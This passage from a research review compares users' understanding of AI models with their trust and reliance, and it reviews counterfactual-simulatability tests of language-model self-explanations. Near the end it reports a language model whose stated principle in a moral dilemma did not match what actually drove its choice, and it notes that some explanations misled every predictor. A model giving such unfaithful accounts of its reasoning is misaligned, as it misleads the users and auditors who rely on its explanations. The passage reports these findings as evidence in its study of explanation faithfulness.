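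The evidence for the second half of this pattern is thin. At 99%, the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013, and the researchers estimated each from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Nobody in the survey chose questions for a model, and the scores relied on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. Respondents also didn't know which model they were judging, so a right answer raised their confidence equally whether it came from GPT-4 or from a much weaker model. Because GPT-4 gave more right answers, people would also have been more confident in it on the questions it got wrong. Somebody who had used GPT-4 for months would have had much more evidence than one answer.

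### Later experiments on people's expectations

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024, revised February 2025) offers an explanation for these mistakes: people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. The study used 414 school mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% and the average person 67%. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult people found a problem. Yet for every additional 10% of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by about 3 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for a human solver. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

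People can keep this assumption even after a lot of experience. In another of their experiments, participants chose between an AI and a human solver 60 times and saw how the chosen solver performed each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like style, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

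Two experiments from 2026 tested how people's beliefs about a system develop when it does several tasks or fails in unexpected places. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task in random order and saw the right answer every time. When their estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Within a task, they changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, requires.

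Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who knows little about an assistant can reasonably treat its grammar mistakes as some evidence of how well it plans travel. The slow updating is a clearer mistake because it delays learning even when people see every right answer.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors in ten attempts at drawing diagrams. The errors were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned $0.50. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 when the errors were on simple diagrams and $0.25 when they were on complex ones,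 but this difference was not significant.

This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people react more strongly to failures on easy problems. Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters how clearly people can see where a system fails, as well as whether it fails where they expected. People don't expect a calculator to hold a conversation, and they use it without hesitation because its limits are so clear. An average bid can't settle this question, because someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and these differences could cancel out.

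*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies between similar-looking requests in ways users can't foresee. The newer experiments support the idea that people transfer expectations too broadly and correct them too slowly. But both 2026 experiments used errors the researchers had planned, so they don't show how well people's expectations fit the models now in use.

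### Whether a map of successes is global understanding

Global understanding, as defined earlier, requires predicting a system's outputs. A user could know exactly which requests a chatbot will answer correctly and still be unable to do this. If the user already knows the right answers, they can predict the output wherever the chatbot succeeds. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and then being sure that an answer will be right doesn't tell them what it will be.

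Knowing which questions a model answers correctly also doesn't tell a user how it fails on the rest. Two chatbots could answer the same questions correctly, but respond differently to the rest, with one saying "I don't know" and the other inventing facts. A user might know exactly which questions each chatbot answers correctly and still be unable to tell their outputs apart.

Such a map depends on the world as well as the model. If people with large loans stopped repaying after a recession, even when they had a co-signer, the loan model's refusals in cases 6 and 8 would become correct, although its outputs would not have changed. Users who knew the model's rule would still be right about it, but what they had learned about where it was wrong would no longer be true.

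Still, knowing where a system succeeds can involve more than remembering its past results. A player who has learned that Marvin fails on small circles can correctly predict an error on a small circle in a colour they have never seen. Like global understanding, this requires knowing a pattern across inputs, and researchers can test it in the same way, with inputs that are new to the user.

It makes sense to report users' knowledge of how a model decides separately from their knowledge of when it is wrong. Someone deciding what to ask a chatbot may benefit more from knowing reliably what it gets right than from being able to predict its wording. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank treats applicants with co-signers differently needs to know what the model decides, even if every decision is correct.

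## Separating understanding from trust in single decisions

A user who knows what a model will decide still has to choose whether to act on the decision. That choice is easy to observe compared with understanding, but it is not a reliable sign of understanding, because people can follow a model they don't understand or reject one they understand perfectly.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

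Trust is the expectation that a system will serve its user well, while reliance is the act of following its output. A loan officer who distrusts the system may follow it anyway because overruling it takes an hour of paperwork. Another may trust it in general but overrule it for a customer they have known for years.

Following a model helps only when the model is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Users over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures both as fractions:

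over-reliance = share of the model's wrong outputs that match the user's decision

under-reliance = share of the model's right outputs that differ from the user's decision.

In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. One of their examples is a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified about 94% of held-out test posts correctly, so someone could reasonably have trusted most of its predictions on similar posts. But LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject, and this is a good reason not to trust it with posts from other sources.

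Understanding and trust can occur in any combination, as four people who deal with the loan model illustrate:

| | Trusts the model | Distrusts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | A manager who thinks people bring a co-signer for a large loan only when they are in trouble | An auditor who objects that the rule penalises co-signers on large loans |
| Doesn't know the rule | A new clerk who has heard that the model is usually right | The refused applicant, after a second refusal despite bringing a co-signer |

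The auditor may still accept many of the model's decisions. For example, both the auditor and the clerk accept the refusal in case 3, where the applicant has a prior default and no co-signer. Someone who saw only their responses to this case could not tell the auditor, who knows the whole rule and distrusts it, from the clerk, who trusts the model without knowing the rule.

Some definitions of trust make it harder to separate from understanding. Rong and colleagues describe trust as a combination of confidence in a model's accuracy, comfort with understanding and using it, and willingness to let it make decisions. Scores on a questionnaire that follows this definition will probably correlate with how well users feel they understand the model, because the questionnaire partly measures that feeling.

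### Why good reliance does not prove understanding

Suppose a user accepts a model's outputs when they are right and rejects them when they are wrong. It is natural to conclude that this user understands the model:

1. The user accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones.
2. Nobody could do this without knowing how the model decides.
3. So the user knows how the model decides.

The second premise is false, because people can judge an output from their own knowledge of the task. Assume again that only applicants with a prior default and no co-signer fail to repay. A loan officer who knows this will accept the model's output in six of the eight cases and reject its refusals in cases 6 and 8. The officer's reliance is perfect, but he or she may never have seen the model before and may have expected it to approve both loans.

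The fractions above can even make people look good at using advice they haven't read. Suppose a user ignores the model and answers yes/no questions correctly with probability t, whether the model is right or wrong. This user's over-reliance and under-reliance are both 1 − t, so an expert who is right 90% of the time would score 10% on each.

Researchers can avoid this by asking for the user's own answer before showing the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the two answers already agree. When they disagree and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes:

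| Before the advice | User keeps their answer | User switches |
|---|---|---|
| User right, model wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| User wrong, model right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

An expert who ignores the model no longer gets a perfect record, because they never switch to its answer when they should. But a user can still do very well by knowing when they are unsure. Suppose someone judges 100 applications. They are sure about 70 and get them all right, and they guess on the other 30 and get half right. The model gets 80% of each group right. The user keeps the answers they are sure of and takes the model's answer on the rest.

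This user switches to the model's answer on all 12 applications where they were wrong and the model was right. They also keep their own answer on 14 of the 17 where they were right and the model was wrong. To do this, all they need to know about the model is that it does better than guessing.

People may also accept an output because they like it. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed people a model's decisions on loan applications. Participants trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan or rightly refuse them one (d = 1.26, where 0.8 counts as large). This may be partly because people who trust a model are more likely to think its refusals are right. In either case, agreeing with a decision is poor evidence that people know how the model decides.

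The reverse inference fails too, since the programmer who knows the loan model's code but nothing about lending can't tell which outputs to reject.

### Predicting, following and correcting a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured these abilities separately in a 2018 study of apartment prices, with four experiments and 3,800 people. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway, and almost always saw the same price from the model.

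Only the presentation of the model varied. Some people saw a model that used two of the facts (the number of bathrooms and the square footage), and others saw one that used all eight. Some could see the weights the model gave to these facts, while others saw only the price it predicted. The two-fact and eight-fact versions were about equally accurate.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's price, saw its actual price, and then gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. This gave three measures:

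simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − u|

prediction error = |a − u|,

where m is the model's price, g is the user's guess at m, u is the user's own estimate, and a is the price the apartment sold for. A small simulation error shows that the user can predict the model, and a small deviation shows that they follow it. For the last two apartments, the unusual ones that the model overpriced, a large deviation was a good sign.

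People who could see the two-feature model's weights predicted its prices best and said they were slightly more confident that its prices were right, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it more closely could have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

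One unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed the source of the error.

| Experiment | What was new | Visible two-feature model easier to predict | Followed more closely | Visible weights made the large error harder to correct |
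|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | – | yes | no | yes |
| 2 (750) | Prices divided by ten | yes | no | yes |
| 3 (1,000) | Users priced every apartment before meeting the model | not tested | no | no |
| 4 (800) | Some users saw a warning about unusual apartments | not tested | not tested | only without the warning |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. The last two experiments support this, because the harm disappeared when people had already priced the apartment themselves or when a message told them its layout was unusual. Another possibility is that people who predicted the model well stayed close to the overly high price they had just written down. That can't be the whole explanation, because nobody had to guess the model's price in the fourth experiment, and the visible weights still did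 harm when there was no warning.

Showing people the model's weights made them much better at predicting its output. Researchers would have missed this if they had measured only how closely people followed the model, because the weights made no difference there. If they had looked only at the three-bathroom apartment, they would have concluded that seeing the weights made people understand the model less.

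That improvement is limited evidence of global understanding, though, because people could see the weights while guessing and calculate the price from them. A pilot for the third experiment provides better evidence. People priced each apartment before seeing the model's price, and those who had seen the two-feature model's weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's. They had apparently learned the weights and started to use them.

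This also complicates a common measure of reliance, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ and u₂ are the user's estimates before and after seeing the model's price. It is 1 if the user adopts the model's price and 0 if they don't move. But someone who has learned to price apartments exactly as the model does starts out at the model's price, so the measure is undefined for the person whom the model has influenced most. The researchers therefore collected all the first estimates before introducing the model.

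### From prediction tests to real decisions

If understanding and reliance are separate, the explanation that helps people most on a prediction test may not help them most with decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two tasks directly. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI, correct 75% of the time, that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

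In the prediction task, 183 people saw each meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and the rest saw either its answer alone or no help at all. Everyone who received explanations saw one kind for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest.

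| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision task: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The prediction task did not show that one kind of explanation would help people catch more of the AI's errors. Trust was also a poor guide to this. In the decision task, people trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists, although they caught fewer of its errors with them. In the prediction task, they trusted it more with the other kind of explanation. The differences in trust are small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

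They think mental effort explains this. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but they can make their own decision by accepting the AI's answer. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people making decisions may have skipped them and trusted the AI.

A third study fits this account. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, like most people in the prediction task. But the sample was very small, and none of the studies measured attention directly.

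These results are a reason for caution about prediction tests that leave the explanations on the screen. We can't tell from this experiment whether people who had learned where the AI's judgements go wrong would have made better decisions.

### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can raise trust without telling people anything about the model. In a psychology experiment, researchers asked people at a library copy machine to let them go first with a few pages. About 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. When the researcher gave the empty reason that they had to make copies, 93% agreed.

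In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same happens with software. They call an explanation placebic if it has the form of an explanation but explains nothing. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch.

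Ten people received no explanations. Ten received placebic explanations, such as that the app needed their mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten learned that the app used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values, and saw the app's certainty level for each recommendation.

| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
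| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it worked | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The placebic explanations raised trust, reliance and the feeling of understanding, although they contained nothing that could help anyone predict the app's next recommendation. With ten people in each group, the results are only suggestive. If the explanations had no effect, a split at least as uneven as zero of ten versus four of ten would still occur about 9% of the time.

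The placebic explanations also had some content. They included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have responded to this promise rather than to the mere form of an explanation.

Later evidence suggests that such explanations don't always work. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI. Some saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. People mostly kept to their own intuitions, and fewer followed the AI when its advice included these bogus explanations than when it included none. This may be because people have their own opinions about songs and can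 check an explanation against them.

Explanations can also lower trust for reasons unrelated to performance. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. A change in trust after an explanation is therefore weak evidence of what people have learned.

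### Measuring both in the same people

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured understanding alongside trust or reliance. The results depend heavily on whether the researchers tested people's understanding or asked them to rate it.

When users rate both their understanding and their trust, the two ratings tend to rise together. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, each additional point of increase in felt understanding after an explanation was associated with an additional increase of about 0.68 points in reported trust. This could mean that understanding builds trust, or only that people who like an explanation rate it highly on every question.

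Kaufman and colleagues showed 438 people seven decisions by a loan model that strongly favoured men, with one of six kinds of explanation. To test understanding, they asked participants whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most, and which features counted for and against approval. Participants also rated their trust in the model. The correlation between test scores and trust was −0.28, so people who understood more tended to trust the model less. The relationship is weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust.

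The model's bias seems to explain why people who understood it better trusted it less. Each extra point on the test went with 0.27 points more perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 points less trust. Multiplied together, that makes about 0.63 points less trust for each extra point on the test. Once the researchers took perceived bias into account, understanding had no significant link to trust. These people resemble the auditor, whose knowledge of what the loan model does leads them to distrust it.

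The negative correlation could partly reflect differences among the six kinds of explanation, because two of them produced both the lowest test scores and the highest trust. But follow-up experiments support the main conclusion. When the researchers added explicit numbers to one of those two explanations, understanding rose and trust fell. Trust also rose, with almost no change in understanding, when they replaced the model with a fairer one.

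The relationship between understanding a model and trusting it depends on what there is to learn about the model. However, Kaufman and colleagues tested people on decisions while the explanations were visible, which measures local understanding. They also asked people about trust without giving them a decision to make, so the correlation does not show whether people would rely on the model.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) measured reliance by asking 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was correct on 70% of them. One group got only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard or one of three chatbots.

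| | Advice only | Dashboard | Chatbot with set questions | Chatbot run by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched when wrong and the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

*A third chatbot, which also commented on the user's own reasons, gave similar results.*

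Explanations made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong, and did not significantly improve their accuracy. He et al. report that reliance correlated strongly with most of their measures of understanding and trust. But most of the understanding measures were ratings, and people who feel they understand an AI may follow it more whether or not they do.

Their one objective measure suggests the opposite. It compared the three features that mattered most to the user's decision with those that mattered most to the AI's. The group with the language-model chatbot did worse on this than any other group with explanations, yet agreed with the AI as often as any other group. However, the measure shows whether users reasoned like the AI, not whether they knew how it reasoned. The auditor would score badly on it by deliberately weighing different features.

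The most relevant experiment for global understanding comes from Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, who asked people to predict the model's outputs without seeing them. The 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices in three stages:

- In the first 20 trials, they saw the AI's price, usually with an explanation, and estimated the true price.
- In the next 20, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the AI's price. They then saw both prices and the explanation.
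- In the last 30, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves.

One group saw interval explanations, which give ranges of feature values for which the AI would have predicted a price 50,000 lower. When all the facts about a house were available, this group chose to rely on the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. But neither this group nor any other showed significantly better global understanding, measured by how well people predicted the AI's prices.

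Röber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interval explanations improve understanding, because the group that saw them gave more accurate prices in the first stage. But the AI's price was on the screen then, and people tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI. So the group could have become more accurate just by staying closer to the AI's price. The second stage is a much better test of understanding, and it showed no difference.

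Even stated trust and reliance are only loosely related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they trusted an AI and how often they agreed with its advice, which accounts for 18% of the variation in agreement. But the correlations for separate groups of participants are negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. Differences between the groups could explain this, in which case the overall correlation would not show that a person who trusts the AI more follows its advice more often.

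Appropriate reliance itself can rise without any improvement in judgement. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and a user accepts a share r of its right outputs and a share w of its wrong ones. The share of outputs that the user handles correctly is

p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

If a model is right 80% of the time and a user accepts half of its outputs at random, the user will correctly accept or reject 50% of them. If the user accepts 90% at random, this rises to 74%, but only because the user accepts more outputs from a model that is usually right. The user is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

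*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported a similar result. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% with the most detailed advice and explanations, but people were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model increased reliance largely on trials where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy did not change. Researchers should therefore report r and w separately.

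### Designs that keep the two apart

These experiments suggest a way to measure understanding and trust separately. The researcher asks for the user's own decision on each case before the user learns anything about the model. The user then learns about the model, predicts its output for each case, sees the output and makes a final decision.

Cases where the user disagrees with the model are the most informative. Suppose four people think the bank should approve case 6, a large loan for someone with a clean record and a co-signer, but the model refuses it.

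| Predicted output | Decision after seeing the refusal | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Approve | Knows what the model does here and rejects it |
| Refuse | Refuse | Knows what the model does here and defers to it |
| Approve | Approve | Doesn't know what the model does here and overrules it |
| Approve | Refuse | Doesn't know what the model does here and defers to it |

If the user had wanted to refuse the loan from the start, they could have predicted the model's answer correctly just by giving their own opinion, and their final decision would not show whether they relied on the model. One case is also weak evidence because the user could guess correctly between two answers, so the researcher needs many such cases, some where the model is right and some where it is wrong.

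Few experiments include enough cases where people initially disagree with the AI. The averages reported by He and colleagues imply that people did so on only three or four of the ten applications, so any score for how well one person relied on the AI depended on those few decisions. A researcher can include more of these cases by running a pilot to find where people's opinions usually differ from the model's output.

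Users also have little reason to think about what the model will do if their bonus depends only on giving the right answer. In the experiment by Röber and colleagues, the only bonus was for estimating house prices accurately in the last stage, so people earned nothing extra for predicting the AI's prices well. That may be one reason no group did better at it. Paying users for matching the model on the prediction question and for the right answer on the decision question would give them a reason to take both seriously.

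Researchers should measure trust with separate questions that don't mention understanding. The trust questionnaire that He and colleagues used includes items on whether the system is understandable and predictable, so part of any correlation between trust scores and felt understanding comes from the wording. It also helps to ask about trust in the output on the screen separately from trust in the model as a whole. The auditor, for example, would rate the refusal in case 3 high and the model low.

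A researcher can test whether understanding affects reliance by varying what people know. For example, the researcher could teach half of the participants the loan model's rule and tell half of each group how often the model is right. If people who know the rule predict the model's outputs better than the others but follow the model just as often, reliance is a poor measure of what they have learned.

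## Predicting a language model from its own explanations

A language model can explain its own answers. If a bank used one to screen loan applications, it could ask the model why it had refused someone and get a fluent paragraph in reply. This self-explanation is like a user's stated rule, but the model writes it. Researchers test it by checking whether a reader can use it to predict how the model will answer related questions.

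### The first version of the test

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply counterfactual simulation to free-form written explanations. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the second answer is correct.

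The test has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models read the explanation and write up to ten related questions.
3. Three people judge which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question.
4. The researchers drop the questions for which it implies no answer.
5. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with what people expected.

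This gives two scores:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model's answer matches people's expectation

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions.

Precision is the same as the soundness of a user's stated rule. Generality is higher when an explanation applies to more varied questions. For example, "humans do not consume meat" applies to more kinds of question than "Muslims do not consume pork".

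Readers often need background knowledge to apply an explanation. Chen and colleagues told readers to follow the explanation where relevant and to fill any gaps with common sense. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, the reader should expect the model to answer yes when asked whether pigs can, because pigs are omnivores.

In the 2023 experiments, people's expectations matched GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions 81% of the time when it had reasoned step by step before answering (a chain-of-thought explanation) and 84% of the time when it had justified its answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). For the older GPT-3.5, both figures were about 77%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

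More convincing explanations were not more useful. People's ratings of an explanation's factual correctness and coherence had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01 to 0.02). Noise in the ratings can't account for this, because the raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.38.

The main weakness is that nobody made predictions without the explanation. Readers knew many of the relevant facts that GPT-4 had learned, so they might have predicted most of its answers anyway. Precision also excludes the questions that an explanation leaves open, about 41% of those the language models had written. Generality doesn't make up for this, because it measures how varied the remaining questions are, not what share of all possible questions they represent.

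### Open-ended text

A reader may be able to predict some of a summary's content, but not its exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits each explanation into small pieces of information called atomic units. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event and any quotations, those are two units. A new article counts as a fair test only if it contains both. Precision is the share of the units that appear in the model's summary of the new article.

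The second task, medical advice, needed an adjustment because an explanation might include both a patient's details, such as a blocked nose, and a recommendation, such as seeing a specialist. The details had to appear in the new question and the recommendations in the new answer.

| Task and type of explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, chain-of-thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
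| News summaries, post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice, chain-of-thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice, post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

*Scores for GPT-4 Turbo, from annotations by students.*

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a skill, such as summarising, better than it can describe how it uses its knowledge. A small change to a medical question can also change the right advice. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but tell them to stop taking a caffeine supplement if they mention that they recently started one.

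These scores show whether the model's outputs were consistent with its explanations. They don't directly show whether people could predict the outputs, because the students made no predictions and only ticked off the units in the new output after seeing it. The study also had no comparison without explanations, and most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event without being told. The researchers had instructed the model to keep its explanations of summaries general, which made it easier for the outputs to match them.

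GPT-4 Turbo, which also did the splitting, made mistakes with 43% of the medical explanations. These mistakes are probably not the main reason for the low medical scores, because precision rose to 1.00 when the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation to follow while it wrote the new output.

### Predicting with and without the explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without the model's explanation. A reader sees a yes/no question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicts how the model will answer it. The reader then sees the model's explanation of its first answer and predicts again.

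The follow-ups came from seven sources. Three language models each wrote a set, as in the 2023 study. The other four sets altered the original question in a controlled way:

- Changing an assumption: a question about a visit by the king of France becomes one about a president, if France had a president instead.
- Substituting a term: "a car" becomes "a sports car".
- Changing a quantity: "all birds" becomes "some birds".
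- Adding facts: a question about whether an animal is a good pet now mentions that it is a large wild tiger.

Two language models acting as judges made most of the predictions. Chain-of-thought explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points and the stronger judge's by 14.9. Post-hoc explanations raised accuracy by 31.5 and 15.6 points, respectively. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted better without explanations.

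Some of the weaker judge's gain may come from answering more often. Hong and Roth report how often the judges guessed, which implies that they could decline to answer. On the questions with added facts, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%. This is below the 50% expected by chance, which would make sense if declining counted as a wrong answer.

The results for people were much weaker. Twenty-eight participants predicted the answers of a "robot", which was really GPT-4, for 50 items with seven follow-ups each.

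| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Substituted term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each of the first seven rows is based on 100 questions, so the overall gain is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 40% of the time. A comparison that accounted for people answering the same questions twice might be more precise, but the evidence that the explanations helped people is weak. The explanations made people slightly better at predicting the model at most, but they raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

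Judging from participants' written reasons, explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would consider police work dangerous.

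### The pull of the first answer

A reader who has just seen the model answer yes may predict another yes. Hong and Roth measure this tendency as the share of predictions that repeat the model's first answer, and compare that share before and after the reader sees the explanation.

Explanations of GPT-4's answers usually made the two judges less likely to repeat its first answer. The effect was largest when that answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up. The share of repeated answers then fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. When the first answer was wrong and the follow-up was one of the four controlled alterations, the change ranged from a 15-point fall to a 1-point rise.

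The reader's task is to predict the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If a model wrongly believes that penguins can fly, it may well give another wrong answer to a reworded question about penguins, and the reader should predict that it will. Hong and Roth confuse the model's answer with the right answer when they regard repetition as clearly undesirable after a wrong first answer. A weaker pull toward the first answer is an improvement only if the model does change its answer.

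Participants can also predict well by assuming that the model will repeat its answer. Some noticed that a follow-up was almost the same question and correctly predicted the same answer, so the explanation could not improve their prediction. A researcher can remove this advantage by choosing follow-ups so that the model changes its answer on half of them, as Hase and Bansal did in their counterfactual test.

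### Normalized simulatability gain

A gain of five points means more when readers were already right 90% of the time than when they were right 50% of the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the accuracy of predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has delivered 10 of the 30 points available, a normalized gain of 33%. Perfect predictions always give 100%, and a misleading explanation gives a negative value. The measure becomes unstable when A₀ is close to 1, because a few answers can then change it a lot.

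Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon quit, came from seven datasets that describe each case by a list of features. The researchers paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in one or two features, which gave 7,000 pairs in total. Using existing cases avoids the unnatural combinations of features that editing a case can produce.

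Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case, first without and then with that model's explanation of its answer to the first. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The same calculation gives about 5% for the people in Hong and Roth's study, although the questions were different.

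The normalized gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, which suggests that gender mattered more than the stated principle. For the ten models whose figures the paper lists, 6% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong.

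Randomness also limits how well anyone can predict a language model, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. To measure this limit, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the questions repeatedly and calculated how well a predictor could do if it knew each model's most likely answers. For Qwen3-32B, the highest achievable normalized gain was 77.8%, and the gain from its explanations was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Most of the shortfall from 100% was therefore not due to randomness.

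### Information about the model or about the question

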